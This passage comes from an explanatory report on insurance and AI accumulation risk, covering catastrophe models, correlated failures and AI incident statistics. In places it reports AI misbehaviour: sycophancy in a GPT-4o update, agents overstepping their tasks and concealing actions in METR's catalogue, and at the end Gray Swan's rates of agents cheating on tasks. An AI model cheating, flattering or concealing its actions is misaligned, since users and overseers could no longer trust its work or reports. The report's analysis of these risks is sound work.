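| 0.7 | multiplies it by 4 |

When alpha is below 1, the largest loss grows faster than the number of members who share it. With an alpha of 0.7 and a minimum loss of 1, the largest of 100 losses is typically around 720, so each member's share of that loss alone is about 7. Someone outside the pool would have about a one-in-four chance of losing that much.

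The economist Rustam Ibragimov proved a similar result in *Portfolio diversification and value at risk under thick-tailedness* (2009). For a broad family of heavy-tailed distributions, spreading risk lowers the loss that an investor exceeds in a given share of years if alpha is above 1, and raises it if alpha is below 1. Yuyu Chen, Paul Embrechts and Ruodu Wang strengthened the second part in *An unexpected stochastic dominance* by showing that the average of independent Pareto losses with an infinite mean is more likely than a single loss to exceed any level above the minimum.

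Some published estimates of alpha for earthquakes, nuclear accidents and cyber losses are below 1, so this result may apply to real risks. But it assumes that losses have no upper limit. If an insurer caps what each policy pays, a large enough pool of independent policies is safe. Caps do not make losses independent, however. In the example with 10,000 policies, a correlation of 0.1 raised the required sum sevenfold even though no policy could pay more than $10,000.

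### Shared providers of AI models

Insurers now face the same question about AI agents, systems that plan and carry out tasks with little human oversight. Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026), in *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, report that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google supply the models behind more than 80% of deployments. A defect in one company's models could therefore cause losses for thousands of policyholders at once, a danger insurers call accumulation risk.

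The 80% figure is a rough guide to how many agents could fail together. It comes from a survey by Menlo Ventures, a venture capital firm, and Trout and colleagues say elsewhere that nobody systematically tracks what share of deployed agents depends on the same three providers. Many of the report's contributors also work for insurers or the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which have a commercial interest in the market the report describes.

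In 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a model then used in ChatGPT, to make it more agreeable, and the same change reached a very large number of users. OpenAI withdrew the update a week later because the model had become sycophantic and could reinforce users' delusions. No part of the service had broken down, so a provider that counted only outages would not have recorded the problem.

Agents also depend on companies other than the model providers. Three cloud companies supply about 60% of the computing, storage and networking that agents use. Researchers found a flaw in Salesforce's agent software that could have exposed customer data at every business using it. A court ruling that widened developers' liability could raise the cost of many unrelated claims on the same day. Agents may also affect one another, much as trading programs have caused sudden market crashes by reacting to each other's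 sales.

Trout and colleagues describe why the failure of one provider might do less damage than you would expect from the 80% figure. Each provider has several families of models, which fail in different ways, and most application developers keep a backup with another provider. Providers also fix flaws quickly. So far, researchers have demonstrated attacks that could affect nearly all agents, but none has caused a major loss.

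Insurers have protected themselves by refusing to cover large outages at model providers and by limiting policies to tens of millions of dollars. This keeps insurers solvent but leaves their customers with the correlated part of the risk. Pricing that part would require catastrophe models for AI, which are at an early stage.

### Does changing provider make the risks independent?

A backup is most useful when the main system visibly stops. In November 2026, Zurich Insurance Group and the University of St. Gallen published research on cases where the main system does not visibly stop. Cueto (2026) explains in *Zurich warns separate AI systems can fail together* that the researchers distinguish concentration, where many organisations rely on one provider, from correlation, where separate systems fail in similar ways because they share data, design or decision logic.

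For example, two banks might use models from different companies to assess loans, and both models might underestimate the same kind of borrower. Neither bank would see an outage, so neither would switch to its backup, and even if they did, the backup might make the same mistake. Trout and colleagues note that agents often keep running normally while producing plausible but wrong results. The first sign of a shared error could be a wave of complaints or lawsuits against companies that appear unrelated.

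The Zurich and St. Gallen researchers based their work on 50 interviews, 36 of them with Zurich's own executives. According to Business Quarter's *Shared AI weaknesses threaten business resilience* (2026), they did not measure how often such failures happen or what they cost. The interviews give good reasons to doubt that the risks from different providers are independent, but they cannot show how strongly those risks are correlated.

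Tests of language models provide some evidence that their errors are correlated. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), Kim, Garg and colleagues compared more than 350 models. On one set of benchmark questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with a third of the time if they had chosen at random among three wrong answers. Models from the same provider or with the same design had more similar errors, so changing provider reduces the correlation somewhat. But the larger and more accurate models had highly correlated errors even when their providers and designs differed. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025), by Goel and colleagues, also found that models' mistakes became more similar as the models became more capable.

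Suppose a company uses a second model to check the first, and each is wrong 5% of the time. If their errors are independent, both are wrong in 0.25% of cases. If their errors have a correlation of 0.4, both are wrong in 2.15% of cases, nearly nine times as often. The second model then misses 43% of the first one's errors.

If two better models are each wrong only 1% of the time but their errors have a correlation of 0.6, both are wrong in about 0.6% of cases. The company has fewer undetected errors than before, but the second model now misses 60% of the first model's errors. The drop in errors would be real progress, but anyone judging by it alone would overestimate how much protection the second model provides.

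These studies are limited evidence about catastrophic losses. They tested models that newer ones have replaced, and most of the questions had a fixed set of answers, unlike the open-ended tasks that agents now perform. They also measured how often models are wrong together on ordinary questions. As with the wind and flood claims, this may be a poor guide to whether the most harmful failures would coincide. Correlated failures could be a more serious problem with many copies of one model that has a flaw in its goals, since the copies would share much more than a tendency to make the same mistakes.

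### CrowdStrike and NotPetya

Ordinary software has already produced failures as closely linked as product D's. On 19 July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows devices. Airlines cancelled thousands of flights, and hospitals postponed treatment. CrowdStrike withdrew the update in less than two hours, but technicians had to repair many of the machines by hand. Parametrix, which insures against cloud outages, estimated that the largest American companies lost $5.4 billion. Cueto notes that the Zurich and St. Gallen researchers use the outage as an example of shared dependence, though it was not directly related to AI.

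In June 2017, hackers whom the American and British governments identified as Russian military took control of the update system for M.E.Doc, a tax program common among businesses in Ukraine, and used it to distribute NotPetya, which looked like ransomware but destroyed data permanently. NotPetya then copied itself from computer to computer, so it also reached machines that had never run M.E.Doc. It disabled the shipping company Maersk in ports around the world, and the White House put the total damage at more than $10 billion. Operating in many countries normally protects a company from local disasters, but it did not protect Maersk, because its offices shared a network.

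The two estimates cover different groups of victims, so they cannot show whether the accident or the attack was worse. In both cases, businesses that looked independent had trusted the same source of updates. A count of past failures made a year before either event would have given little warning of it.

The accident is easier to prevent than a deliberate attack. CrowdStrike now releases such updates in stages, so a fault that crashes computers immediately should appear on a small number of them before the rest receive it. If the first stage had reached 1% of the affected devices, about 85,000 would have crashed instead of 8.5 million. An attacker who controls the updates can defeat this precaution by distributing harmful code that does nothing until a chosen date, after every computer has received it.

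## How do catastrophe modellers compare risks that have little history?

On 24 August 1992, Hurricane Andrew struck Florida south of Miami and led to about 680,000 insurance claims in the state. Insurers had based their prices mainly on past claims, which included nothing like it. They later came to rely on catastrophe models, computer simulations that estimate losses from thousands of possible disasters, most of which have never happened.

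### What did insurers expect before Andrew?

Karen Clark founded the modelling company Applied Insurance Research (AIR) in 1987. In PropertyCasualty360's *Are Insurers Prepared for Hurricane Andrew II* (2016), she recalls that insurers thought the worst hurricane anywhere on the American coast would cost them $7 billion. Lecomte and Gahagan (1998), in *Hurricane Insurance Protection in Florida*, report that weather experts similarly believed the worst case was below $10 billion. Hurricane Andrew then cost insurers $15.5 billion.

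According to PropertyCasualty360's *Through His Eyes* (2012), the industry had based its worst case for Florida on Hurricane Hugo, which cost insurers about $4 billion in 1989. But Hugo's strongest winds had hit a thinly populated part of South Carolina. Clark (1992) pointed out in *Hurricane Andrew’s Message to Insurers* that Hugo and Andrew were about equally intense, but that Dade County, where Andrew struck, had more than half as many people as all of South Carolina.

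Recent claims were also a poor guide because few hurricanes had hit Florida in the 1970s and 1980s. Seven hurricanes of the two strongest categories struck the state between 1900 and 1997, or one every 14 years. At that rate, a twenty-year record has a 24% chance of containing none. The value of insured property on Florida's coast rose from $333 billion in 1980 to $872 billion in 1993. Reinsurers, the companies that insure insurers, were unlikely to notice where this growth was concentrated because they asked only for each state's premiums by type of insurance.

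Before the 1992 season, AIR's model had indicated that a major hurricane in Miami could cost more than $30 billion, but few people believed it. A few hours after Hurricane Andrew made landfall, AIR estimated a loss of about $13 billion. Churney and Ma (2012), who worked for the company, recall that the industry doubted this figure too.

### Which insurers failed?

Lecomte and Gahagan count nine insurers that failed as a direct result of the storm. Eight were small Florida companies, each with between $1.4 million and $4.4 million in surplus (assets minus liabilities). The ninth, MCA Insurance Company of Oklahoma, had $24 million and sold most of its policies in Florida. Together the nine had about $43 million in surplus and left more than $400 million in unpaid claims.

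Florida's guarantee fund paid these claims by charging the surviving insurers, and the charge bankrupted a tenth company, American Property and Casualty. Other counts of the failures range from 11 to 16, partly because some include failures in 1993.

Fortune's *A New Way to Bet on Disasters* (1997) reports that a $4 billion loss left even State Farm Fire & Casualty, the largest US home insurer, insolvent until its parent company rescued it.

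### How does a catastrophe model work?

Actuaries commonly used five to 25 years of claims to estimate catastrophe losses, according to the American Academy of Actuaries' *Uses of Catastrophe Model Output* (2018). That period is too short for severe hurricanes, and even less adequate for large earthquakes, which may strike a city only once in several centuries. A catastrophe model uses separate evidence about hazards and buildings, which is more plentiful than evidence about insured losses. For example, almost 1,000 tropical storms formed in the North Atlantic between 1871 and 1993, and about 180 reached Florida. A storm that hit an empty beach in 1900 produced no claims, but the record of it helps modellers estimate how often such storms occur.

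The model has four parts, which run in order:

- The event module simulates thousands of disasters. Each hurricane has a path, a strength and a yearly rate.
- The hazard module calculates local intensity, such as the highest wind speed or the depth of flooding at each insured address.
- The vulnerability module estimates how much damage that intensity would do, given features such as a building's age and construction. The average damage as a share of the building's value is the mean damage ratio.
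- The financial module divides the loss between policyholders, insurers and reinsurers according to their contracts.

The vulnerability module must also estimate how much the damage varies around its average. Suppose a hurricane hits houses worth $300,000 each, the mean damage ratio is 10%, and homeowners pay the first $5,000 of any damage. If every house has exactly $30,000 of damage, the insurer pays $25,000 per house. If one house in ten is destroyed and the others are unharmed, the insurer pays $295,000 for each destroyed house, which averages $29,500 across all the houses.

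Errors in the damage estimate can also be correlated across houses. If builders fastened the roofs badly across a whole suburb, the model will underestimate the damage to every house, and the error will not average out over a portfolio of thousands. Investigators found after Hurricane Andrew that builders had often ignored building codes, which made the losses worse. *Notes on Using Property Catastrophe Model Results* (Homer and Li, 2017) describes a common type of model output that lists the independent and correlated parts of this uncertainty separately for each event.

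### The measures modellers use

Modellers call expected harm the average annual loss. They calculate it by multiplying each event's yearly rate by its mean loss and adding up the results.

An occurrence exceedance curve is based on each year's largest single loss, and an aggregate exceedance curve is based on the year's total. Homer and Li illustrate the difference with four simulated years. The first and last each have one loss of 100, the second has none, and the third has losses of 500 and 300. The largest single loss is 500, but the largest yearly total is 800. The average annual loss is 250.

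The probable maximum loss is the loss at a chosen return period. Losses have a 1% chance of exceeding the 100-year probable maximum loss in any year, so it is not a true maximum. The rating agency A.M. Best asks insurers for their 100-year figure for wind and their 250-year figure for earthquakes.

Probable maximum loss can show concentration that a count of policies would miss. After Hurricane Andrew, Florida created an insurer of last resort for people who could not buy cover elsewhere. Between late 1996 and early 1998, its policies fell by 60%, from 937,000 to 372,000, but its 100-year probable maximum loss fell by only 43%, from $4.8 billion to $2.75 billion. The loss probably fell less because three counties in South Florida still accounted for 83% of the value it insured.

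Expected shortfall is the average loss in the worst 1% of years, or in another chosen share. Unlike the probable maximum loss, it reflects how bad those years are.

### Comparing three events

Suppose a town faces only three possible disasters, with losses in millions of dollars:

| Event | Yearly rate | Loss | Share of incidents | Average annual loss | Share of average annual loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
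| Hailstorm | 0.1 | 10 | 82% | 1 | 8% |
| Flood | 0.02 | 100 | 16% | 2 | 15% |
| Earthquake | 0.002 | 5,000 | 2% | 10 | 77% |
| All | 0.122 | | 100% | 13 | 100% |

Hailstorms are by far the most common disaster, but earthquakes cause most of the expected loss. A fifty-year record would probably not show this, because it has a 90% chance of containing no earthquake.

The 100-year probable maximum loss also does not reflect the earthquake. The chance of a loss of at least 100 is about 2.2% a year, and the chance of a loss of 5,000 is about 0.2%. The 1% level falls between them, so the 100-year loss is only 100. Expected shortfall, the average loss in the worst 1% of years, is about 1,080, because about a fifth of those years have an earthquake and the rest have a flood (0.2 × 5,000 + 0.8 × 100).

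The next table shows what happens if the modeller has the wrong rate for the earthquake.

| Earthquake's yearly rate | Average annual loss | One-in-100-year loss | Expected shortfall, worst 1% of years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 100 | about 100 |
| 0.002 | 13 | 100 | about 1,080 |
| 0.004 | 23 | 100 | about 2,060 |

An insurer that looked only at its one-in-100-year loss would see no difference between a town where earthquakes are impossible and one where they happen every 250 years. Expected shortfall shows the difference, but it depends heavily on the earthquake rate, which is hard to estimate. The modeller must also have thought of the earthquake, since an event missing from the simulation adds nothing to any of these measures.

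Clark made a related criticism of probable maximum loss in 2016. Models generally put the 100-year loss from Texas hurricanes at around $40 billion, but a hurricane of the strength expected once in 100 years could cost over $150 billion if it hit near Houston or Galveston. Both figures can be right because most of the Texas coast has few people, so the chance of such a storm hitting the most expensive place is well below 1% a year. Clark's company at the time sold an alternative method based on such storms, but the criticism applies whatever method an insurer uses.

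### How accurate are the models?

AIR's estimate of the losses from Hurricane Andrew was about 16% too low, but it was much closer than the industry's early estimates of around $5 billion. AIR already knew where the storm had struck and how strong it was, so its success was evidence that the model could estimate damage, but didn't test the model's hurricane frequencies.

Modellers have since used claims from later storms to improve their damage estimates, according to Claims Journal's *Cat Models Impact After Hurricane Andrew* (2017). This should make the models more accurate, but it also means that matching those storms is not an independent test of the models.

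The rates of extreme losses are much harder to test. Suppose a model gives a 100-year loss for one region, and no loss has exceeded it in the 34 years since Andrew. A record like this has a 71% chance of occurring if the model is right and a 50% chance if such losses are twice as frequent, so it barely helps us tell which is true. Combining twenty regions would be more informative, because we would expect about seven such losses if the model is right and about 14 if the true rate is double. But this test would require the regions to be independent and the modellers to keep their old forecasts.

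Florida set up a commission in 1995 to review hurricane models, and home insurers there can use a model to justify their rates only if the commission has accepted it. Such reviews can find errors in the science or software, but they can't provide the centuries of data that modellers lack.

Models from different companies also disagree. Insurance Journal's *When Andrew Returns* (2026) reports estimates of what Hurricane Andrew would cost insurers if it followed the same path today. RMS and Verisk put the loss at roughly $100 billion, while Karen Clark & Company puts it at $70 billion. The larger figure is more than 40% higher, although both are for the same storm. Estimates of a 100-year loss could differ more, because they also depend on how often each company expects such storms to occur.

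Some users average several models. Florida's state catastrophe fund has used a weighted average of five. Homer and Li explain that averaging the models' probabilities gives a different result from averaging their losses. In the three-event example, suppose one model includes the earthquake and another leaves it out. Averaging their probabilities gives a 5,000 loss once in 1,000 years. Averaging their 1,000-year losses of 5,000 and 100 gives 2,550, an amount that neither model predicts for any event. Neither method corrects an error that all the models share.

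### What changes when an attacker chooses the target?

Catastrophe models are weaker for terrorism and cyberattacks because how often each event happens depends on what people do to prevent it. Suppose two cities each have a 1% chance per year of a storm that costs $100 million. Their combined expected loss is $2 million a year. If one city makes its buildings stormproof, the expected loss falls to $1 million. Now suppose the threat is a group that attacks one of the two cities every fifty years on average, and each attack also costs $100 million. If one city becomes impossible to attack, the group can choose the other, and the expected loss stays at $2 million.

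An attacker can also look for the target where an attack would do the most damage. Engineers may still be able to estimate the damage from a bomb of a given size, but a list of past attacks is a poor guide to where the next one will be.

Insurance can affect how often a crime occurs. Trout and colleagues note that some scholars think insurance against ransomware has encouraged the crime by making it more profitable. For similar reasons, they expect that insurers will always struggle to price criminal misuse of AI.

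Modellers can study a specific scenario without estimating how likely it is. Each year, the US Federal Insurance Office asks insurers that cover terrorism to model a particular attack. The results can show whether an insurer would survive the attack, but modellers cannot include the scenario in an average annual loss or an exceedance curve without a yearly rate.

Even the number of events can be disputed. After the attacks on the World Trade Center in 2001, billions of dollars in insurance payments depended on whether the destruction of the two towers counted as one event or two.

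### AI catastrophe models in 2026

Trout and colleagues sort accumulation risk from AI agents into single points of failure, such as a large model provider; outside causes that affect many separate systems, such as a court ruling; and interactions between agents. A model of these risks would need the same four parts as a hurricane model, and most are missing. Researchers can describe possible events but have nothing like a century of storm records from which to estimate how often they happen. Nobody has the map that a hazard module would need, showing which businesses depend on which models, cloud services and tools.

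Modellers have more evidence about vulnerability. Developers and outside testers try to make AI systems fail, which helps to show how severe a failure could be. Performance tests can show how often a system fails in ordinary use. But these tests mostly examine one agent at a time. Trout and colleagues estimate that at most fifty people worldwide work full-time on failures that emerge when many agents interact.

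The financial module would be difficult too, because many policies never mention AI. As of March 2026, over 90% of insurers' exposure to AI agents was in such policies. An insurer might not know how much AI risk it has taken on until it receives claims.

Cyber insurance is a partial precedent for AI. The Lloyd's insurance market and the Cambridge Centre for Risk Studies have developed detailed scenarios for cyber catastrophes. Trout and colleagues want modellers to do the same for AI and to estimate one-in-100-year and one-in-250-year losses. Without a defensible way to estimate how often such losses would occur, however, the figures would mostly reflect the modellers' judgement.

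AI systems also change much faster than buildings, so a model of AI losses could be out of date within months. Trout and colleagues consider accumulation risk low or manageable for now, partly because insurers exclude much of it, but expect the risk to grow quickly. They also think incidents are becoming less frequent relative to use while the worst ones become more severe.

### What will private insurers cover?

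The Insurance Services Office drafts policy forms for American insurers. Since January 2026, its standard wording has allowed them to exclude generative AI from general liability policies. Insurers including W. R. Berkley and Cincinnati Financial have filed their own exclusions. Regulators have approved more than 80% of such forms.

A few insurers now sell cover specifically for AI, with limits of up to $50 million. This cover can include false statements by a model, data leaks and copyright infringement. The usual exclusion for failures at a model provider may be hard to enforce. If an agent gives a customer false information, an insurer without detailed logs may be unable to tell whether the cause was the provider's model or the way another company set it up.

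For larger disasters, Trout and colleagues expect private insurers to provide limited cover for losses below $50 billion and almost none above that. They place the CrowdStrike outage below this threshold, and the 2001 attacks and the COVID-19 pandemic above it. They estimate that the attacks cost the United States about $150 billion in today's money, and they put the pandemic at about $20 trillion. AI-enabled bioterrorism and loss of control over an AI system would also belong above the threshold.

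The $50 billion figure is a rule of thumb, and size alone does not explain it. A repeat of Hurricane Andrew would cost insurers $70 billion to $100 billion, yet they still sell hurricane cover in Florida. They can estimate how often storms occur and where the insured buildings are, and they can balance Florida's risk against unrelated disasters elsewhere. Insurers of AI lack most of this information, and a single failure could affect their customers in every country.

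Three of the authors, including the lead author, work for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which also maintains one of the four AI standards the paper compares. This conflict, which they disclose, is a reason for caution about the paper's prediction that businesses could buy billions of dollars of AI cover by 2030. Its doubts about cover above $50 billion are less obviously self-serving because they suggest a limit to the market, but insurers could also benefit if governments agreed to pay for the largest losses.

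The American system for insuring against nuclear accidents is one possible model. Private insurers cover roughly the first $500 million, the nuclear industry collectively covers about the next $13 billion, and the government is responsible for anything beyond that. Insurers provide less than 4% of this private cover. Trout and colleagues suggest a similar arrangement for AI, in which developers would insure one another through a jointly owned company. They also suggest catastrophe bonds, though these provide only about 0.5% of cyber cover.

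Leaving the largest losses uninsured could make a disaster worse. After the September 11 attacks, insurers excluded terrorism from many policies. This stopped construction projects and grounded airlines that needed insurance to operate, until governments stepped in. Leaving these losses uninsured also limits what people can learn from the price of AI insurance. A policy that pays at most $50 million can be cheap even if a $100 billion disaster is fairly likely, because the insurer would pay for so little of the damage.

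## What do counts of AI incidents show?

Most AI incident databases record events that journalists have reported. Abraham, Chen and colleagues (2026) point out in *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* that the number of recorded incidents can rise because the systems cause harm more often per use, because more people are using them, or because the press is paying more attention. The count alone cannot show which of these has happened.

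### How does an incident enter a database?

The AI Incident Database (AIID) relies on people to submit reports, most of them news stories. It groups reports about the same event into one incident. In October 2025 it held about 5,300 reports of 1,200 incidents.

Other researchers have automated the search for incidents. *RiskNet* (Zhang, Ye and colleagues, 2026) began with 683 million items, nearly all of them news articles in English or Chinese. Filtering left 5.35 million about AI, and a language model picked out 777,000 that discussed a risk. Only about 265,000 of those described a specific event, with an identifiable actor, an AI system, and a date or place.

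The number of incidents depended on how strictly the program grouped these reports. When a report could join a group by matching any one of its members, a single group ended up with more than 260,000 reports. Zhang and colleagues therefore required every report in a group to match every other, which produced 54,386 incidents. On a test set with 351 known incidents, their method found 476, so it probably splits some events into several.

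A database can also include incidents based on criteria other than harm. *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, a catalogue from the evaluation group METR, lists 44 cases in which an AI agent clearly acted against its user's intention. METR scores them on how far the agent overstepped its task and how much it concealed, so a case can score highly even if the agent did little damage.

Press coverage is heavy-tailed. In RiskNet, the average incident has 4.9 reports, but 30% have only one and the most covered has 151. Zhang and colleagues fitted a power law with an exponent of 2.53, which corresponds to an alpha of about 1.5 if the exponent describes the density, as is usual. The most covered incident may have more than 151 reports, because the program searched for each report's matches only among the 150 most similar texts and the 150 with the most similar event details.

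The number of reports about an incident does not measure its harm. A chatbot's embarrassing answer may get a hundred stories, while a fault that wrongly denies thousands of people a benefit gets one. But coverage does affect the count of incidents, since an event needs at least one report to enter the database. If 30% of the known incidents had only one report, many others probably had none and were never counted.

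California provides a rare check on press-based counts, because companies that test autonomous vehicles there must report every collision within ten days. Abraham and colleagues compared these reports with the AIID from January 2019 to February 2025. The state recorded up to 22 collisions a month, while the AIID never recorded more than four incidents. The correlation between the monthly counts was only 0.12, and at most 0.20 after allowing for reporting delays. After the company Cruise suspended its driverless cars in October 2023, its collisions fell almost to zero, but the AIID count rose because the press covered the suspension.

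### Does the MIT count show that misuse is the larger danger?

The MIT AI Incident Tracker takes incidents from the AIID and classifies them by type and severity. Giudici, Sarabia and Vei (2026), in *Measuring AI harms with multidimensional Lorenz Zonoids*, give the totals from its export of 10 June 2026:

| Domain | Incidents | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious actors | 567 | 38% |
| AI system safety, failures and limitations | 314 | 21% |
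| Discrimination and toxicity | 243 | 16% |
| Misinformation | 196 | 13% |
| Privacy and security | 112 | 7% |
| Human-computer interaction | 42 | 3% |
| Socioeconomic and environmental harms | 24 | 2% |
| All | 1,498 | 100% |

Malicious actors account for 1.8 times as many incidents as system failures. System failures would still cause more expected harm if the average one did more than 1.8 times as much harm as the average malicious incident. A 1.8-fold difference in severity is small, far smaller than the one between earthquakes and floods.

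The table also doesn't cleanly separate misuse from accidents. Much discrimination by AI systems is unintended, such as bias in a program that screens job applicants. If all 243 incidents in the discrimination domain were accidents, adding them to the system failures would give 557, almost the same as the number for malicious actors.

In RiskNet, which uses a finer version of the same classification, the most common category is a kind of accident, lack of capability or robustness (19.8%). It is followed by "cyberattacks, weapons and mass harm" (18.2%) and fraud (11.8%). A language model assigned these categories, and its labels agreed only moderately with those of human experts, so the small gap between the top two is weak evidence that the first is more common.

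Some kinds of incident are also more likely than others to become public. A fake video of a politician reaches journalists as soon as it spreads, whereas a company whose AI system fails internally has good reason to keep quiet. The count of malicious incidents is therefore probably more complete than the count of failures. Neither count includes catastrophes that have not yet happened, which are the main subject of the dispute about misuse and accidents.

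### What happens when researchers add severity?

Each incident in the MIT export has ratings from 0 to 5 for ten kinds of harm, such as physical, financial and environmental. Direct, indirect and inferred harm are rated separately, so each incident has 30 ratings. The ratings only rank severity, so a 4 is worse than a 2 but not necessarily twice as bad, and an analyst cannot use them to calculate a mean.

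Giudici and colleagues first measured how strongly the ratings for each kind of harm were skewed towards the high end. For direct harm, malicious content scored highest and environmental harm lowest. They then combined the direct, indirect and inferred ratings using a version of the Gini index, a measure of inequality. This almost reversed the order, with environmental harm first, followed by infrastructure, property, physical and democracy-related harm, and malicious content last.

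The index measures how unevenly incidents fall across the five positive ratings, so it is high when most of them share one rating, even a low one. Its high value for environmental harm is therefore not evidence that a few huge incidents cause most of that harm. If every incident had the same rating for all three types of harm, the index would be about 0.462, and for environmental harm it is 0.461. Since environmental harm also leans least towards the high ratings, nearly all its ratings must be the same low one. Giudici and colleagues warn that a high value does not by itself indicate greater severity, and suggest only that these categories may deserve a closer look.

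The ratings don't show how much the most severe incidents differ in size, for example in direct financial harm. Of the 1,498 incidents, 1,166 are rated 1 and ten are rated 5. One of those ten losses could be a thousand times larger than the others, and it would still be rated 5 because the scale stops there.

Abraham and colleagues weighted 75 autonomous-vehicle incidents from 2014 to early 2025 by severity. Of these, 33 were rated negligible, 39 minor and three substantial. They gave these levels weights of 1, 3 and 10, with 50 for a severe incident. The number of incidents showed no trend over time. The weighted total rose slightly, but not significantly at the 5% level (p = 0.078).

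The ratings are a weak basis for that comparison because they come from a field about national security. No incident is rated severe, although a Tesla driver died in 2016 and an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in 2018. One of the three incidents rated substantial concerns allegations that Tesla misrepresented what its cars could do.

Correcting just the two fatal crashes to a severe rating would raise the total weight of the 75 incidents from 180 to about 275, and the two crashes would account for more than a third of the new total. The upward trend would also weaken or disappear, because both crashes happened in the first half of the period.

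### Fewer incidents per use, larger losses

Trout and colleagues report that AI incidents per unit of use fell by about 80% between 2023 and 2025, while the largest losses appear to be growing. The 80% figure comes from two indices that the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company built, each starting at 1 in 2023.

The incident index averages four series: generative AI incidents in the AIID, lawsuits, and one series each from OpenAI and Anthropic on things such as banned accounts and material reported to a US child-protection centre. The usage index averages the number of people using Gemini and ChatGPT, the number of ChatGPT messages, the volume of text and other data that models process, and business spending on access to models. Business spending counts twice because the other series mostly reflect consumer use.

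| | 2023 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Incident index | 1 | 3.8 |
| Usage index | 1 | 19.3 |
| Incidents per unit of use | 1 | 0.20 |

The number of incidents almost quadrupled, although the rate fell. A business deciding whether to use an AI agent would care more about the rate, while a regulator or an emergency service would care more about the number.

The fall does not depend on any single series. Leaving out one at a time gives a 2025 rate between 0.11 and 0.31, and the rate also fell in 35 of the 36 versions that left out two. But there are only three yearly figures, and the incident index mixes very different things, including lawsuits, which are allegations, and account bans, which may have prevented harm. Trout and colleagues also suspect that the press reports a shrinking share of failures as AI becomes routine, which would exaggerate the fall.

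The only comparison within one company shows a much smaller improvement. Between 2024 and 2025, OpenAI's moderation figures grew 5.1-fold and ChatGPT messages grew 5.8-fold, so moderation figures per message fell by only about 12%. The true improvement may have been greater, since a company that invests in detection finds more violations.

Trout and colleagues rely mainly on examples to argue that the largest losses are growing. In 2022 an Air Canada chatbot invented a refund policy. In 2025 Wolf River Electric, a solar company, was in court with Google over false statements in AI search results, and the solar company said those statements had lost it contracts worth tens of millions of dollars. Families have since filed a growing number of wrongful-death suits against AI companies, and Trout and colleagues think each could settle for millions or tens of millions.

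A few examples cannot establish a trend, and some of these amounts are only what the plaintiffs claim. The largest loss should also grow as the number of incidents grows, even if the severity distribution has not changed. With an alpha of 1, having 3.8 times as many incidents would typically make the largest loss 3.8 times as big. The increase from one refund to tens of millions of dollars is far greater, so if the examples are representative, severity itself has probably increased.

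Both trends could be real, and together they could leave users worse off. If the rate of incidents fell by 80% while mean severity grew more than fivefold, expected harm per unit of use would rise. We can't rule this out from the indices because they don't include the size of losses.

### Can models with the same error rate differ in severity?

Tests of language models don't depend on press coverage, because the tester sees every answer. In *ERRORQUAKE*, Wang (2026) asked 21 models with downloadable weights 10,000 factual questions. The questions covered eight subjects, including law, biology and finance, at five levels of difficulty. Some were designed to make a model invent an answer.

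AI judges scored each answer from 0 to 4 in steps of 0.5. A correct answer scores 0, the wrong year for a major event scores 2, an answer built around a wrong central claim scores 3, and an invented court case scores 4. Three people also scored a sample of 519 answers.

Wang described each model's errors with a formula that seismologists use for earthquakes:

log₁₀ N = a − b*m*

Here *N* is the number of errors that score *m* or more, *a* depends on how many errors the model makes, and *b* is the slope. A smaller slope means a heavier tail. Each extra point of severity makes errors about 4.5 times rarer with a slope of 0.655 and about 13 times rarer with a slope of 1.122.

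Wang reports these slopes for DeepSeek-V3.2 and Ministral-14B, which both had an error rate of 0.586. Wang calls this pair the clearest example of models that make errors equally often but have different tails. When Wang used scores based on human ratings, 85 of the 210 possible pairs of models had similar error rates and clearly different slopes. With the AI judges alone, 31 pairs did.

The DeepSeek and Ministral pair is a poor example, however, as Wang's own counts of severe errors show:

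| Severity score of at least | DeepSeek-V3.2, errors per million questions | Ministral-14B, errors per million questions |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 150,125 | 208,218 |
| 2.0 | 69,424 | 99,975 |
| 2.5 | 11,028 | 18,291 |
| 3.0 | 4,261 | 4,260 |
| 3.5 | 501 | 752 |

DeepSeek-V3.2 made fewer errors than Ministral-14B at every level except 3.0, where each made 17 errors in about 4,000 questions, even though DeepSeek-V3.2 supposedly has the heavier tail.

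The slopes differ mainly because the fitting method used a different starting point for each model. It included all of DeepSeek's errors but only the Ministral errors that scored at least 2.5. If DeepSeek's fit also starts at 2.5, its slope is about 0.93. Only 44 DeepSeek errors and 73 Ministral errors were above that level, so the remaining difference could easily be chance.

Another pair of models supports Wang's general point better. On the full set of questions, Gemma-3-4B and Llama-4-Maverick had error rates of 0.558 and 0.554. Gemma made 371 errors that scored 3 or more, while Llama made at most 107. One of the two judges often failed to score small models' answers, which may explain part of the gap. The two models' slopes, 1.038 and 1.199, are too close to distinguish with confidence, so counting errors above a stated severity was more informative. When Wang did this for every pair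 with similar error rates, 58 pairs differed significantly.

Several checks that Wang had specified in advance failed. Reducing the scale from nine levels to seven or five reordered the slopes, giving rank correlations with the original order of 0.43 and 0.16, far below the target of 0.85. Correcting for judges who exaggerated errors gave a correlation of 0.847, just below the target. This exaggeration was common. A human rater who audited 340 answers that the judges had scored 2 thought a third deserved 0 or 0.5. Larger models appeared to have heavier tails, but this pattern reversed when Wang included milder errors in the fit.

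The scale stops at 4, so no model's tail can continue indefinitely as a Pareto tail does, and Wang uses "heavy-tailed" only to describe how errors behave within the scale. A pure power law was not the best fit for any model.

The comparison with earthquakes is also loose. Each extra point of earthquake magnitude represents about 32 times as much energy, but nobody knows how much extra harm a point on Wang's scale represents. For example, an invented court case scores 4 whether a student reads it or a lawyer cites it in court.

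### Gray Swan's cheating rates

Many published comparisons of AI models report only how often something happens. In December 2026, the AI security company Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which includes a ranking of 20 models by how often they cheat on ordinary tasks. Each model's score is the share of runs in which the agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios.

OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated least, in 0.8% of runs, according to InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026). Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5 each cheated in 4.1%, Grok 4.7 in 50.9% and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%. Google's newer Gemini 4 Neon cheated in 8.0%.

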